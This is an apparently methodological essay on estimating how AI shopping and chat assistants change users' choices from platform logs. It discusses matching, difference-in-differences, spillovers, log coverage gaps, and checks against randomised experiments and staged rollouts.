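- The gap of 0.301 was lasting. If people chose partners according to a passing phase in their diet, both members of a pair would return to similar levels and there would be little bias.
- The same gap existed among people who could be matched. It may have been smaller among people with the same favourite shop.
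- The other matching variables did not capture lasting tastes. To the extent that they did, the drift would be smaller.
- The 0.43 describes persistence within each group. It comes from a regression that also included other habits, so the true figure could be higher.

The study's defence against regression to the mean is inconclusive. People with healthy partners improved more whether they had previously eaten well or badly, but groups returning to different averages would show the same pattern. They would also show the dose-response result if people whose partners differed more also differed more in their lasting tastes.

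Under Ham and Miratrix's condition, matching on an earlier score with a reliability of about 0.43 reduces bias only if the influence of lasting tastes more than doubled, or fell by more than about a third, when people gained a partner. Neither change seems likely, so an unmatched estimate might have been less biased in this respect.

Anyone with access to the purchase log could check whether the drift is real by looking at earlier purchases. The median person appears in the log for 578 days, so many of the matched users should have another six months of purchases from before the matching period. If those who later joined healthy eaters were already eating better than their matches in those months, the drift is real, but if the pairs were eating equally well, the concern largely disappears. Publishing the unmatched estimate and the standard deviation of the scores would also help.

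### When there is hardly anyone left to match

Matching requires overlap: people of every kind in the study could plausibly have been either users or non-users. More than a billion people now use AI assistants, and in some groups non-users are becoming rare. If 95% of the students at a university use one, there are 19 users for each non-user. A student who avoids chatbots on principle might have to be the comparison for all 19, and her reasons for avoiding them may also affect how she studies, reads and shops.

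Close matches may be scarce at Ctrip, even though non-adopters outnumber adopters by about 15 to 1, because an area under the curve of 0.962 implies that the predictions for the two groups are far apart. If the predictions followed bell curves of equal width, the typical adopter would be 2.5 standard deviations above the typical non-adopter. At the typical adopter's level there would be only about two non-adopters for every three adopters, and even fewer at higher levels. The true overlap is probably better, since some of the activity behind the 0.962 figure came after adoption.

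Researchers usually drop people without a good match. Yuan and colleagues lost 43% of their Replika users this way. Their results apply to Replika users who wrote much like people in the comparison groups, and may not hold for the heaviest or loneliest users, whose wellbeing is presumably the main concern.

Comparing earlier with later adopters only postpones the problem, because the last people to start are a small and perhaps unusual group too.

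### Comparison users who have an assistant after all

Some comparison users get advice from other AI assistants, which a shop's log does not record. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* cites an Adobe survey in which 38% of US consumers had used generative AI for online shopping, compared with the 6% who had tried Ctrip's assistant. The countries and questions differ, but a platform's logs may well miss most of the AI advice its customers receive.

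Let the true effect of starting to use an assistant be 10 points, and let 30% of the comparison group start using one that the log does not record. If it affects them equally, their average rises by 3 points for that reason alone, and the estimate is

$$10 - 0.3\times 10 = 7 \text{ points}.$$

A survey of comparison users could help correct this. Dividing 7 by the 70% who really have no assistant recovers the true effect of 10. If the true share of hidden users were 50%, the same estimate of 7 would imply an effect of 14, so the correction depends on the survey's accuracy.

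Comparison users who started using AI long ago and have settled into new habits don't reduce the estimate in this way, because their behavior is no longer changing. But they do change what the estimate means, since the study then compares adopters partly with people who already use AI. Adopters may also drop ChatGPT when they start using the shop's assistant, in which case the study measures the effect of switching.

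The Reddit study is particularly exposed to this problem because it sorted people by what they posted about. Someone in its general group could talk to Replika every night without mentioning it on Reddit. The researchers removed 45 people whose posts placed them in more than one group, but they could not detect users who never posted about Replika. If Replika increases loneliness, these hidden users in the general group would make the study understate the effect.

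### When one person's assistant affects someone else

An assistant can also affect comparison users who never open it. An adopter might cook a cheap dish the assistant suggested, and a friend in the comparison group might copy the recipe and buy the same store-brand beans. If the assistant shifts adopters' choices by 10 points and comparison users' choices by 2, the estimate falls to 8.

Yuan and colleagues interviewed a user who described debating strangers online with his Replika's help: "My replika and I are like a team." These strangers are like the Reddit users in a comparison group, and his chatbot may affect what they post. If the arguments upset them, their posts would also show more distress, and the study would understate any harm to chatbot users.

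Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. For example, if an assistant starts recommending a small hotel that is full every night, adopters might book 10 more of its rooms a week. Other users would then book 10 fewer, because the hotel has no more rooms to sell. If the two groups are the same size, difference-in-differences gives 10 − (−10) = 20 rooms, twice the change among adopters, even though the hotel's total bookings stay the same.

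Close matching can make spillovers worse. Customers of the same age who use the same branch in the same month match closely, but they are more likely to know each other and to compete for the same goods. Gligorić and colleagues argue that allowing each focal user only one new partner prevents spillovers on campus. They acknowledge that the design can't capture more complex social networks, and two matched users with the same favourite shop could still have eaten at the same crowded table. Choosing comparison users from another branch or town reduces this contact, but local prices and events will then be less similar for the matched users.

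## Does a change in the logs mean that a user's choices changed?

Even if a study has fully accounted for selection, so that the assistant caused the whole estimated effect, that effect is only a change in what the log records. A customer's log can change while her purchases stay the same. If her purchases do change, she may still want the same things as before.

### Choices that leave the log

In a hypothetical example, a customer buys 25 items a week. She then starts asking a general chatbot for meal plans, and it links some ingredients to a rival shop.

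| Items a week (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket that keeps the log | 20, of which 6 store-brand (30%) | 15, of which 3 store-brand (20%) |
| Rival shop | 5, of which 2 store-brand (40%) | 10, of which 5 store-brand (50%) |
| Both shops | 25, of which 8 store-brand (32%) | 25, of which 8 store-brand (32%) |

If her matches don't change, the difference-in-differences estimate of the chatbot's effect is a 10-point drop in the store-brand share. The supermarket has lost sales, but she buys as much store-brand food as before.

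The same can happen when the log misses some of a person's devices. Let $Y_t$ be what someone does in period $t$ and $c_t$ the share of it that the log captures. The recorded change is

$$c_2Y_2 - c_1Y_1 = c_2(Y_2 - Y_1) + (c_2 - c_1)Y_1.$$

If the log always captures 60% of a person's searches, a real fall of 10 appears as a fall of 6, which is too small but in the right direction. If the assistant moves some searching to a phone and coverage drops to 50%, someone who still makes 40 searches a week appears to drop from 24 to 20. The parallel trends assumption doesn't rule out this error, because the assistant did cause the drop in recorded searches.

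Gaps in coverage are common. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering digital trace data biases* that commercial web-tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy missed devices or browsers for more than 70% of participants. The gaps depended mainly on which devices people used and how many, so matching on age or gender would do little to even them out. The search study by Shi and colleagues uses only desktop records, so a household that moved its questions from Google on a desktop computer to the ChatGPT app on a phone would count as searching less.

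Random assignment doesn't solve this problem either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. When readers searched the newspaper's archive, some saw an AI answer above the usual results and others did not. The researchers measured the share of readers who encountered any of the 14 most widely read topics. The AI answers lowered that share from 36.9% to 35.1% when only opened articles were counted, but raised it to 55.4% when the answers were counted too. The second figure has its own weakness, because the answers appeared automatically and nobody knows how much of them people read.

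A better log records what a person does across services. In *Changing Their Tune*, Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) used matching and difference-in-differences to study people who took up Spotify. Their data came from a recommendation service that records listening on more than 100 devices and programs. Six to twelve months after adoption, these people were playing 49% more music overall, but less through iTunes and similar programs. From an iTunes log alone, they would have seemed to be losing interest in music.

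An assistant can replace searches, page views and clicks without changing what the user buys, so final purchases across all shops and devices are a fairly robust outcome, while counts of those earlier steps are not. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. If someone compares three kettles in a chat and buys the one she would have bought anyway, her browsing logs show no page views for the other two.

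### Help, information or a change of taste

Suppose the purchases themselves have changed. A simple model has a person choose the option $j$ with the highest value of

$$E[u_\theta(j) \mid I] - c_j,$$

where $\theta$ stands for her tastes, $I$ for what she knows, and $c_j$ for the cost and trouble of finding and getting the option. An assistant can change any of the three. One customer has always meant to save money, and the assistant puts the cheap pasta at the top of her list (a lower $c_j$). Another learns that the cheap pasta has the same ingredients as the branded one (a change in $I$). A third comes to care less about brands (a change in $\theta$). All three now buy store-brand pasta.

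| What the assistant did | After use stops | Options it never mentioned | Users with firm habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with an existing preference | Choices go back to what they were | No change, apart from sales lost to options that are now easier to find | Little change, since they already find what they want |
| Gave information | The change lasts while people remember it | Change only where the same fact applies | Little change if they already know the products |
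| Changed the preference | The change lasts | Change wherever the newly valued quality appears | Change as well |

A researcher can test whether the assistant's help explains a change by looking at what users do when the assistant is unavailable. An outage or a withdrawn feature provides a better test than users who quit by choice, because those users may have changed in other ways. If the store-brand share rose from 20% to 29% with the assistant and fell to 21% during a month without it, help would explain most of the rise. If the share stayed at 29%, the result would be harder to interpret, because saved shopping lists and new habits can sustain a change after the help ends.

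Splitting users by whether they had bought the product before onset tests whether the change came from information. *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) applied this idea to adverts for a new brand of yogurt. Adverts that inform should mainly affect people who have never tried the brand, while adverts that give it prestige should also affect people who have. The yogurt adverts mainly affected people who had not tried the brand, so Ackerberg concluded that the adverts worked mostly by informing people.

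An experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, supports the same reasoning with data on beliefs. For each user, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomly divided the algorithm's 750 top-ranked films into three groups. The site left the first group alone, asked users what they expected of some films in the second, and both asked about and recommended films in the third. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the first group. Drawing attention to a film added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added 1.8. Recommendations changed people's expectations mostly where they had been unsure, as the information explanation predicts.

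Recommending a film did not measurably change what users expected of similar films. A lack of change in options the assistant didn't mention is therefore weak evidence against the explanation that it changed users' choices by giving them information.

Testing whether preferences changed requires choices that neither help nor new information should affect. The researcher could take pairs of products that a customer had bought several times before onset and look only at later orders made without the assistant, when both products were in stock and cost the same as before. If her choices between them shift more than her match's do, her tastes may have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests measuring changes in preferences against a baseline policy and, where nobody can observe the preferences, comparing what people do in a fixed decision context.

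Leaving out orders made with the assistant also avoids mistaking a change in its suggestions for a change in the customer's tastes. If a customer accepts 30% of the assistant's suggestions in March and 50% in June, her tastes may have moved towards its suggestions, or it may have started suggesting more of what she already liked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that these explanations are difficult to separate when a system keeps learning from its users.

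People may still not know everything about a product they use often. *Beyond expert users* (2026) borrows a distinction from economics between features that anyone can judge at once, such as price, those that people learn about through use, and those that take expert knowledge to judge, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric. Someone who has eaten a yogurt for years knows how it tastes but may not know what its additives do. If an assistant tells her and she switches, her logs will look like those of someone whose tastes have changed. She may also never have had a view about additives, in which case the assistant helped her form a preference rather than replace one.

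### What action histories cannot reveal

Some explanations of behaviour are impossible to tell apart even with a complete record of what people do. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a user who learns by trial and error. She repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option $k$ turns out well with a fixed probability $\mu_k$ that she doesn't know. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees her picks but not the outcomes.

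Now suppose that her perception is biased. She sees a good outcome as good with probability $u$, and a bad outcome as good with probability $v$, whatever she believed beforehand. Option $k$ then seems good to her with probability

$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1-\mu_k).$$

Two restaurants serve a good meal 60% and 20% of the time. With $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, their meals seem good to a biased diner 51% and 27% of the time. In another town, an unbiased diner chooses between restaurants that really are good 51% and 27% of the time. If both diners start with the same beliefs, their first picks have the same probabilities. Whichever restaurant they pick, their next impression is equally likely to be good, so they update in the same way and their second picks also have the same probabilities. The same is true of every later visit, so their histories have the same distribution at any length, and no method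 that uses only the visits can identify the biased diner better than guessing. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, the researchers' classifiers were right half the time.

The bias can reverse the ranking. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, the restaurants seem good 50% and 70% of the time, so the diner comes to favour the worse one. Her log looks like that of a diner who has found the better one.

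Under confirmation bias, by contrast, people discount bad outcomes more as they become surer of an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever. Whether action histories alone can reveal this bias is an open question, but an observer can reveal it by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user who was already confident and explains away failures keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two types became about 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds if the observer could force the user's picks, and after 27 if the observer could only make the user's own picks fail. The same intervention cannot detect the restaurant kind of bias when $v = 0$, because biased and unbiased users then both see every forced failure as a failure. When $v > 0$, it breaks the exact match between them, but the researchers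 do not work out how well it separates the two.

Difference-in-differences can still detect that an assistant changed people's choices, but the theorem limits what anyone can conclude about why. An assistant that praises a brand might lead customers to overlook the brand's faults, while another might find them products that suit them better. If customers hold the same beliefs at onset, then by the restaurant argument both assistants could produce the same purchases from then on.

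Real logs differ from the model in ways that may help. They often contain refunds or ratings, which give some evidence of how purchases turned out. Comparison users also buy many of the same products, so if a brand's quality improves for everyone, their purchases should reflect it. Those purchases are less informative about whether a product suits one particular person. People also don't follow Thompson sampling exactly, so the two explanations may not match perfectly, but a researcher could use the difference only by knowing how people actually decide.

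The remedy would work poorly with real users. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive them away, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A spoiled batch of yogurt would be a natural version of the intervention, but it would probably cause only one or two failures.

### Changes that an average misses

When an average of zero hides opposite effects, as it may have done with light and heavy searchers, splitting the sample reveals them only if the researcher guesses which groups to compare. A more general check is to compare how much the changes *vary* in each group. Let $\tau_i$ be the assistant's effect on person $i$, and $\Delta_i$ the change that person would have made without it. Among adopters,

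$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i + \tau_i) = \mathrm{Var}(\Delta_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\tau_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_i, \tau_i).$$

Suppose adopters' store-brand shares change by the same amount on average as their matches' shares, but the changes have a standard deviation of 8 points for adopters and 5 for matches. Suppose also that without the assistant, adopters' changes would have varied as much as their matches' did, and that the assistant's effects are unrelated to those changes. The effects then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64 - 25} \approx 6.2$ points. So the assistant changed many people's store-brand shares by several points, although we can't tell from this check which people.

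A change in variety can also leave the average untouched. Imagine that half of a shop's customers buy only tea and half buy only coffee, and that an assistant persuades everyone to alternate. Tea's average share stays at 50%, yet every customer now buys two drinks instead of one. Lee and colleagues measure variety with the effective number of topics,

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of a person's reading that falls on topic $k$. Four topics in equal shares give $N = 4$, and four in unequal shares give less. In their experiment, the average reader's number rose from 4.58 to 5.55 when AI answers counted as reading, but was 4.61 when only opened articles counted. The assistant gave people more varied information without making the articles they chose any more varied. The size of the rise also depends on how the software sorts articles into topics, since another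 version of the topic model gave an increase of 0.32 instead of 0.97.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that delegating decisions to AI agents made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse.

Variety for each person and variety across everyone need separate measures, because they can move in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues used an index of concentration that is 0 when visits are spread evenly over websites and 1 when they all go to one site. Across all households, visits that came from Google were about 3.5 times as concentrated as visits that came from ChatGPT. But in weeks when a household followed at least five links from each, its visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated (0.107 against 0.075). Each household seems to have used ChatGPT to reach a few sites, but those sites differed between households.

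## How do the estimates compare with experiments and rollouts?

An experiment that measures the same effect can show how far to trust an estimate from logs. Researchers with access to Facebook's data made this comparison for links shared by friends and for advertising, and the two cases gave very different results. They adjusted for people's earlier behaviour instead of subtracting it, so their comparisons mainly test the matching part of the design.

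### Links that friends share

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, analysed an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some posts of links shared by friends from users' News Feeds. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time when they saw a friend's post of it, and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid the post. Seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

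The researchers then set the hidden posts aside and used only the data a log would contain. They compared users who had seen a friend share a link with users who had not, within groups of users who had similar propensity scores.

| What the comparison adjusted for | How many times as likely sharing became | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender, friendships and general activity | 20.0 | 195% |
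| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of these | 7.4 | just under 10% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | |

The most useful covariate was the number of links a person had shared from the same website in the previous six months. Adding it to age and gender helped more than adding thousands of facts about other websites. For a supermarket, the equivalent would be past purchases of the products under study.

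That remedy requires a record of users' past interest. Every method was about equally wrong for the fifth of websites that had been least popular before the experiment, because hardly anyone had yet had a chance to show an interest in them. A study of whether an assistant leads people to a newly launched brand would have the same problem.

The size of the error also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the unadjusted estimate was 0.126 and the true effect was 0.111, so the estimate was only 13% too high. People rarely share a link without first seeing a friend share it, so the difference can't be overstated by much. People buy plenty of store-brand pasta without an assistant, so this limit would not apply to a supermarket study.

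### Advertisements

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, made a similar check on 15 campaigns at Facebook. In half of them, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates. They also calculated that, for some campaigns, a missing variable would have to explain more than all the recorded variables together to correct the estimates.

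*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, including interests, recent activity and up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser. Each experiment made a random group of users eligible to see an ad and withheld it from the rest. The log-based estimates used only the eligible users, comparing those who saw the ad with those who did not.

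The table gives the median lift, which is the number of actions an ad caused as a percentage of the actions that users who saw the ad would have taken anyway. Double machine learning is a newer method that models both who sees an ad and who acts.

| Action | Experiment | Propensity-score matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product | 29% | 173% | 83% |
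| Middle steps, such as adding it to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying it | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Suppose 1,050 people who saw an ad bought the product. If the ad's true lift was 5%, it caused 50 of those purchases, but a researcher who estimated a lift of 64% would credit it with about 410.

Matching came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison did in roughly 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the action, but it removed at least four fifths of the error in only 8% to 15% of cases. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

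Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad and favours users who seem likely to respond. It doesn't keep full records of these auctions, so researchers can't tell why one user saw the ad and a similar user didn't.

### Which result applies to assistants?

The links people share mostly reflect lasting interests, which six months of records can capture. Ads tend to reach people who are about to buy, and a coming purchase is much harder to see in earlier records. Both kinds of selection occur with assistants. Matching might work fairly well for someone who tries ChatGPT because she likes gadgets, but badly for someone who opens a shop's assistant because her kettle broke this morning.

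A shop's assistant therefore seems closer to the advertising case, particularly to campaigns aimed at people who already know the shop. Subtracting earlier behaviour would not correct for a need like the broken kettle, which begins at onset. The comparison is not exact, because Facebook's algorithm chose who saw the ads, whereas people choose to open an assistant.

No published study seems to have checked a log-based estimate of an assistant's effect on its users' choices against an experiment. The closest studies randomise access but don't estimate the effect from logs alone. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), for example, reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Access made no material difference to whether they attended appointments, bought medication or completed diagnostic tests. A researcher with the same records could match chatbot users with non-users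 among the patients given access, and see whether the estimated effect was still close to zero.

Until someone does this, the better evidence on assistants comes from cases where something other than the user's own decision affected who had one or when they got it.

### A tool that reached one country later

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. The company launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, and in Australia eleven weeks later. This was a staged rollout, like that of ChatGPT Search described earlier.

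*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare petitions from the three countries that got Change.org's AI tool early with petitions from Australia. The analysis left out the 26 weeks before the launch because Change.org had been testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of access (95% interval) | Level before the tool |
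|---|---|---|
| Median length | +54 words (47 to 60) | 110 words |
| Median reading level | +1.5 school grades (1.1 to 1.8) | Grade 8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | +0.056 (0.049 to 0.063) | 0.240 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | −2.5 points (−6.4 to +1.3) | |

Independent raters judged petitions from after the launch to be better written and more persuasive, but petitions were no more likely to get a first comment or ten signatures. The interval for comments includes both a small improvement and a fairly large decline.

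These are the average effects of *access* to the tool on everyone who published a petition in the three countries, including people who didn't use it. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in those weeks. They did not try to measure its effect on the people who used it, because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes.

The main threat to these estimates is some other event that happened in only one group of countries. Australia held a national referendum two weeks after the October launch, which could easily have affected what Australians petitioned about. Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India to the comparison countries and reached the same conclusions, so the referendum probably doesn't explain the changes in the text. The estimates also assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends across the 26-week gap.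 With so few countries, the intervals may not fully reflect how much one country can drift from the others by chance.

A new tool can also change *who* writes petitions. If it attracted people with less experience, the average petition could do worse even if the tool helped everyone who used it. The number of petition writers did not follow parallel trends before the launch, so the researchers forecast it from earlier patterns and found no clear change.

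Another analysis covered 4,611 people in the three early countries who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer, compared with 6% longer among those who had access both times or neither time. This supports the main result on length.

The evidence that access to the tool harmed petitions is weaker. The odds of getting a comment fell by 25% for people who gained access between petitions, but by 34% for people who had access both times. Since the odds also fell for people whose access didn't change, gaining access may not explain the 25% fall.

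The study burdened Change.org's users very little, since Australians only had to wait eleven weeks for the tool. The researchers needed public petitions and the launch dates, which the company's staff confirmed. The comparison window was short, however, because all four countries had the tool once Australia got it.

### Browsing habits from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT almost everywhere at once, so researchers couldn't use countries that got it later as a comparison group. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) instead used an instrument, something that affects whether people adopt a technology but has no other connection to the outcome.

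Their instrument was based on what households did online in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. They used a language model to judge which activities on each website ChatGPT could help with, then calculated the share of each household's browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with most activities. Homework and reference sites scored high, and video and social media sites scored low. Households with a higher share had more to gain from ChatGPT and were more likely to try it.

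The study covers 42,886 households in Comscore's panel and compares their browsing in 2024 with their browsing in 2022. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of the 2021 share raised the probability of having used ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised the logarithm of leisure browsing time by 0.029. If the instrument affects leisure only through ChatGPT, the effect of adoption is the ratio of the two:

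$$\frac{\text{change in leisure browsing per unit of the instrument}}{\text{change in adoption per unit of the instrument}} = \frac{0.029}{0.019} \approx 1.5.$$

The regression estimate is 1.512, or about 150 log points, which taken literally means that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by $e^{1.512} \approx 4.5$. Time on productive sites did not measurably change. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes chores and study faster, and that people spend the time they save on leisure.

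The estimates are very imprecise. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for leisure browsing of about 1.1 to 18 times its earlier level. The interval for productive browsing runs from a fall of roughly 60% to almost a tripling, so the estimate is weak evidence that productive browsing stayed the same.

The ratio relies on an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Here it requires that households with different habits in 2021 would have had the same change in leisure browsing by 2024 if nobody had used ChatGPT, after allowing for income, age, region and the broad types of website they visited. A household with a teenager might violate this assumption. For example, she might have used the family computer for online lessons and revision in 2021, then left school and be using it for games by 2024. The household would score high on the instrument, and its leisure browsing would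 rise whether or not anyone used ChatGPT.

Even a small violation matters, because the formula divides it by 0.019. If each unit of the instrument raised leisure browsing by just 1% for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would rise by 0.01/0.019 ≈ 0.53 log points. ChatGPT would then appear to increase leisure browsing by about 70% even if it had no effect.

High-scoring and low-scoring households followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release. Their leisure browsing diverged mainly in 2024, when their adoption also diverged. This is evidence against many alternative explanations, but not against others, such as a teenager leaving school in 2024.

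The data also leave out phone use. If high-scoring households were more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone, the true difference in adoption is larger than 0.019 and the true effect is smaller than 1.5. As in the search studies, some browsing may also have moved between devices without changing in total.

Even if the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because it suited what they already did online, and may not apply to people who tried it out of curiosity. The approach doesn't require withholding an assistant from anyone, but it does require years of earlier records and a very large sample.

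### Access and use at Alibaba

Randomly assigning access to an assistant makes access independent of people's needs, but people still choose whether to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 5,940 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send its messages, edit them or ignore them.

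Workers with access used a suggestion in 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of these workers never used one. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't gives the effect of access, called the intention-to-treat effect. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale.

The researchers then used random assignment as an instrument for use. The arithmetic is the same as in the household study:

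$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{use with access} - \text{use without access}}.$$

The estimated effect of use on ratings is 0.184 points, about four times the 0.042-point effect of access. Together, the two figures imply that access raised use by about 23 percentage points in the ratings data (0.042/0.184 ≈ 0.23). The 0.184-point estimate describes going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat, although only about 6% of workers with access used them that much.

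A manager who wants to know what happens if the company offers the tool needs the effect of access, averaged over everyone offered it, whether or not they use it. A matched comparison of adopters and non-adopters tries to estimate the effect on people who use the tool, so its estimate may well be larger than one from an experiment that reports only the effect of access.

The estimated effect of use again assumes that access changes nothing for workers who don't use the suggestions (an exclusion restriction). Ni and colleagues support this by showing no significant effects among workers who never used one. But the log counts a suggestion as used only if the worker sent it or copied and edited it, so it would miss a worker who read the diagnosis, found it helpful and typed a reply from scratch. The 18% who never used a suggestion may also have stopped looking at them, in which case testing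 that group would not detect this kind of influence. If such replies were common, the estimated effect of use is too large.

In the experiment, newer workers and those with lower ratings chose to use the assistant more. If Alibaba had only compared the ratings of frequent and infrequent users, the assistant could have looked harmful even though it raised ratings on average.

Ratings rose on average but fell among the fifth of workers who had the highest ratings beforehand, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. There was no detectable change in how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

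All the participants had been in the job for less than a year, so the results may not apply to more experienced workers. The results also concern how people work, not what they choose to buy. Alibaba only had to delay the tool by four weeks for about 3,000 workers, but nobody outside the company could have run the experiment.

### Seven experiments at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the supermarket example. It reports seven randomised experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and a third was an employee.

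The experiments tested AI in different parts of the business, such as translating searches and writing product descriptions. Each included between about 30,000 and 13.7 million customers or products. The effects on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase. Better search queries and product descriptions each raised sales by about 2% to 3%.

The 16.3% gain comes from the only one of the seven experiments in which shoppers talked to an AI assistant before buying. Its 44,614 customers had each asked a question about one of the platform's own products. Two thirds of them got an AI chatbot that could answer in any language, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available. The result therefore measures the effect of getting an AI answer rather than none. A human adviser or a good FAQ page might have produced much of the same gain.

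It is also less precise than you might expect from the sample size, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Customers in this experiment spent an average of \$1.86, with a standard deviation of \$9.75. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 28% for the increase in sales.

Across the experiments, sales rose mainly because more people bought something, while the average order stayed about the same size. Walmart reports that customers who use its assistant place orders about 35% larger. The two companies and their tools differ, but we would expect this contrast if much of Walmart's gap came from selection.

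Average order size is hard to interpret even in an experiment, though. If a chatbot persuades hesitant shoppers to make small purchases, the average order gets smaller although nobody spends less. Random assignment makes customers with and without the chatbot comparable, but not necessarily the ones who buy.

Each estimate applies to the kind of person who entered that experiment. For the chatbot, these were people who already had a question. Spillovers could bias the comparison if, for example, customers with better search results bought up the stock that others wanted. Fang and colleagues think this unlikely because the customers who received AI and made a purchase were less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers. Most of the experiments were short, and some lasted only a week, so their estimates may include a novelty effect that fades.

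The platform lost some sales by withholding tools that turned out to work. A larger limitation for studying influence is that the main results measure how much people bought, not *which* products they chose.

### Combining a small experiment with the log

A company can use both an experiment and a matched comparison. It can withhold the assistant from a small random group of customers, called a holdout, and use that group to measure the error in the estimate from matched logs.

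Suppose the supermarket launches its assistant for everyone except 5,000 randomly chosen customers. After three months, 30% of the customers with access have used it. The average store-brand share has risen by 5.6 points among all customers with access and by 5.0 points among the 5,000 without it. The effect of access is 0.6 points, and the effect of use is 0.6/0.3 = 2 points.

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the effect of use is about $8/(\sqrt{5000}\times 0.3) \approx 0.38$, and the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7 points. Matching adopters with non-adopters in the log gives an estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 0.1. The matched estimate is more precise but about 1 point too high, with an interval for that error of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points.

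The supermarket can now use the log for questions that the holdout is too small to answer. Imagine it wants the effect on customers over 65, who make up 5% of the holdout. With only 250 of them, the holdout's estimate would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is nearly useless. The matched log gives 4 points for this group with a standard error of 0.3. The supermarket can subtract the error it has measured:

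$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{over 65}} = \underbrace{4}_{\text{log, over 65}} - (\underbrace{3}_{\text{log, everyone}} - \underbrace{2}_{\text{holdout, everyone}}) = 3 \text{ points}.$$

The standard error is now about 0.5. The method works only if the log estimate is off by the same amount for older customers as for everyone else. It may not be, since the error in the Facebook studies varied with a website's popularity and between advertising campaigns. The supermarket should first measure the error separately in a few large groups, such as new and long-standing customers. If it differs a lot between them, applying the overall error to a small group is risky.

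The two estimates must also be of the same effect. Matching usually drops adopters who have no close counterpart, so the supermarket should exclude the same kinds of customer from the holdout comparison, using only data from before the launch. Both comparisons should cover the same weeks. The supermarket should also draw the holdout before the launch, because taking the assistant away from people who are used to it measures the effect of losing it.

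The holdout needs to be much larger when few people use the assistant. If only 10% used it, the standard error in the example would be 1.1 points instead of 0.38, and the supermarket would need to hold out 45,000 customers to get the same precision.

### Without the company's help

An outsider can't withhold a shop's assistant, but can randomly encourage people to use one. A university could recruit 2,000 people who agree to share their shopping records, and give half of them a short lesson in using an assistant for groceries. Suppose 60% of those given the lesson then use an assistant, compared with 40% of the others, and the store-brand share of the group given the lesson rises by 0.4 points more. Dividing this by the difference in use gives an effect of 0.4/0.2 = 2 points.

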